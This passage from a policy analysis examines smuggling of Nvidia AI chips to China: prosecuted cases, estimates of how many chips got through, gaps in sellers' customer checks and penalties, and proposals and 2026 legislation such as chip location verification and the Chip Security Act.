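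A second case, Operation Gatekeeper, involved buyers inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Others allegedly used straw buyers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that required no export licence. Workers then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. BIS's 2025 guidance focuses on buyers abroad, so a seller that followed it closely could still have treated these orders as low risk.

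A seller's checks on its customers don't help if the seller is part of the scheme. In Florida, prosecutors accused Brian Raymond of obtaining Nvidia chips through his own electronics company for export by a firm called Janford Realtor. The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men* reported that 400 chips reached China before officials blocked two more shipments. Raymond's suppliers could have asked who his company was selling the chips to. The name Janford Realtor suggests a real estate business, which would be unlikely to use them.

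In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the supplier Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with arranging for a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were really for China. Prosecutors allege that the company bought $2.5 billion worth and that the defendants used false papers and dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech* reported that Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

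According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Southeast Asian company didn't have the capacity to store or use all the servers it bought. A data-centre check could have revealed that, but only if someone outside the sales department had done it, because the people who knew the customer best had reasons not to ask questions, as they did at Cadence.

### How many chips get through?

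Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The main estimates count either chips or "H100-equivalents", in which a faster chip counts as more than one H100.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
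| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS started from reported cases and ran thousands of simulations of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them on. The researchers also found 132 offers of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces but considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable.

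Epoch AI combined two estimates of AI chip smuggling. For the first, it added up alleged diversions, then adjusted the total down for false reports and up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000, which is reasonably close for such different methods.

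The diversion figures are weaker than they look because two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents: Super Micro, with 141,000, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. The Megaspeed figure covers chips missing from Nvidia's count, which Nvidia says are in warehouses. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing, which would reduce the documented total to 171,000.

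The estimate also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for 10% to 80%. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk projected forward from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI drew partly on CNAS's work for its count of dealers.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, but countries often record the same trade differently, for example when goods pass through a third port.

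Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a lot of chips, so the controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling. The estimates can't show how much smuggling the customer checks prevented. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many orders sellers refused and what happened to those buyers, and sellers don't publish this.

### Who notices the bad buyers?

In publicly known cases, outsiders usually noticed the problem first. US officials spotted suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024, an anonymous tip led to the Aperia arrests in Singapore, and reporters traced the Nvidia rack in Shanghai. Among the sellers, a Californian firm questioned the Thai order, Nvidia blocked Megaspeed after officials raised concerns, and Cadence's lawyers found CSCC five years late.

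Inspections by sellers don't always prevent smuggling. One broker told reporters that his $120 million order, for a Chinese appliance maker, was large enough to require a site visit from Nvidia. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

This record probably makes sellers' checks look less effective than they are, because the public cases are mostly ones in which the checks failed. When a distributor turns away a suspicious buyer, it has no reason to announce it, and no prosecutor brings a case.

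Officials can't make up for many of those failures. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). One officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025). By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking Congress for 65. The whole enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million (Kessler, 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*), less than a sixth of the value of the Blackwell chip shipment that reached Megaspeed in November 2025.

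Sellers that relied on a name search between October 2025 and July 2026 were also checking an outdated Entity List. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that BIS had added no entries since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. She also cited reports that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

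Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's count. The three large settlements he described involved chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software. None of them penalized an AI chip supplier for poor customer checks. A supplier with poor checks faces a serious legal risk, but has little precedent for judging how BIS would treat it.

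### Why ask the seller to check at all?

Sellers profit from the sales they are supposed to question. A vice-president at Cadence complained that holding deliveries to CSCC over a late payment was losing business to competitors. Penalties are meant to outweigh that incentive, but how well they work depends on the seller's profit margin.

Suppose a seller knowingly makes an illegal sale, and BIS imposes the civil maximum of twice the sale's value whenever it detects one. On average, the sale is still profitable if the chance of detection is less than half the seller's margin:

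- A distributor with an assumed margin of 5% profits if the chance is below 2.5%.
- A chip maker with an assumed margin of 70% profits if the chance is below 35%.

If a quarter of smuggling is detected, as Epoch AI assumes, the maximum civil penalty would deter the distributor but not the chip maker. This estimate leaves out prison, criminal fines and loss of reputation, which all matter to a large company. It also assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum, which it doesn't. Still, the estimate supports Peters's case for higher penalties and suggests that they matter most for companies at the top of the supply chain.

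Another objection is that ownership records can be accurate and still reveal little, as Megaspeed's were. This is a good reason to check more than ownership records, but a weaker reason to doubt customer checks as a whole. In both the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases, the clearest warning was that the buyer had more hardware than it seemed able to use, and a seller can check for that whatever the ownership records show.

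Small distributors also have less money to spend on checks. Nvidia can pay for investigators, while a firm that sells 20 servers a month may have one person who handles compliance along with other work. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) argues that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the burden manageable. BIS could limit the burden by requiring the most expensive checks only for large orders, or for small orders that add up to a large one.

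Lawful companies with Chinese founders complain instead that a nervous sales team might refuse anyone with a Chinese name because that is quicker than checking. Sellers can reduce this risk by asking every buyer of a large order the same questions. Protecting lawful buyers from delay is harder. The average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. A seller that applies for a licence just to be safe can therefore delay its customer's order by about two months.

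A refused buyer may also go to another supplier, which is easy when the refusal is private, as Nvidia's block on Megaspeed was. Switching is harder when the refusal comes from near the top of the supply chain, because few companies make chips this good. CNAS found that of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. A refusal by Nvidia that every server maker knew about could therefore end a smuggling scheme, while a distributor's refusal might only delay it by a week.

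### What could close the gaps

Each of the main proposals would deal with a different weakness.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared refusal lists | A buyer refused by one supplier can go to the next | New companies, and buyers nobody has refused yet |
| Independent audits | Sellers and buyers check themselves | Hardware that moves after the audit |
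| Verified beneficial ownership | Registers accept what companies declare | Who manages the company, pays for the chips and uses them |
| Mandatory KYC like that of banks | Most customer checks are only guidance | Buyers who lie convincingly |
| Chip location verification | Sellers can't see where hardware goes after delivery | Who is using the chips |

A refusal list shared among suppliers would have helped most after Nvidia privately blocked Megaspeed in June 2025. It would need safeguards, because one seller's mistake could shut a lawful company out of the whole market. Competing suppliers could also break competition law by agreeing whom to refuse. A government-run list, with reasons and a right of appeal, would avoid some of these problems, but it would start to resemble the Entity List and might be just as slow.

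Independent audits would be most useful where sales staff have a reason to ignore problems. BIS ordered Cadence to do internal audits, which is odd because Cadence employees had hidden the problem from the company's compliance department. An outside auditor has fewer ties to the company but still depends on whoever pays for the audit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that auditors should check serial numbers and not just count machines.

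CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and allowing only approved logistics companies to carry chips. Those companies would use digital shipping records and tell BIS if a shipment didn't arrive on time. This would help against servers disappearing on the way to a data centre, but not against a cloud provider accepting delivery and selling them a year later.

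**Verified beneficial ownership** is probably the least useful of the five in a case like Megaspeed's. Officials could confirm that Tan Yong Pong owns Swiftdata without learning who financed the chips. Verification would be more useful for companies with offshore parents, and for enforcing the Affiliates Rule if it returns.

**Mandatory KYC** would turn much of BIS's advice into law. It could also require chip sellers to report suspicious activity, as banks must, which sellers generally don't have to do now. CNAS suggests that BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice whenever controlled chips cross a border or change owners, which would give it a record of resales abroad. Small distributors would face higher costs than under any of the other proposals, unless small orders were exempt.

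**Chip location verification** addresses the largest gap, which is what happens after delivery. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less from a server in Singapore means the chip is within about 500 kilometres, which could be Johor but not Shenzhen. A slow response proves less, since distance or a poor connection could cause it.

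Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses this kind of delay, along with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that it covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. TechRadar also reported that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses.

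Software can't locate a chip that is switched off, but a missing report could still be a useful warning. If a server maker has shipped 1,000 machines and only 400 have reported after three months, someone should look for the other 600.

None of these proposals does much about employees who know the truth and keep quiet. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does by giving them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. At those rates, a whistleblower would have received $14 million to $42 million of Cadence's $140 million penalty, far more than most salespeople earn in commission.

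### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could cover boards in a warehouse, which location software can't detect. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If a customer blocked an inspection, as Megaspeed did, that might well count as credible information.

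The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two others:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- The Match Act would put pressure on US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It has little to do with customer checks on AI chips.

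The House passed its version of the defence bill in July without comparable measures (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The Senate's version contained all three by November, but the White House had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final version of the annual defence bill. This was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither chamber had voted on the final package as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

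Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. That argument is harder to make now that Nvidia requires its own customers to track chips.

The AI Overwatch Act could also strengthen the legal basis of BIS's November rule on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would do so more directly, but only the House has passed it.
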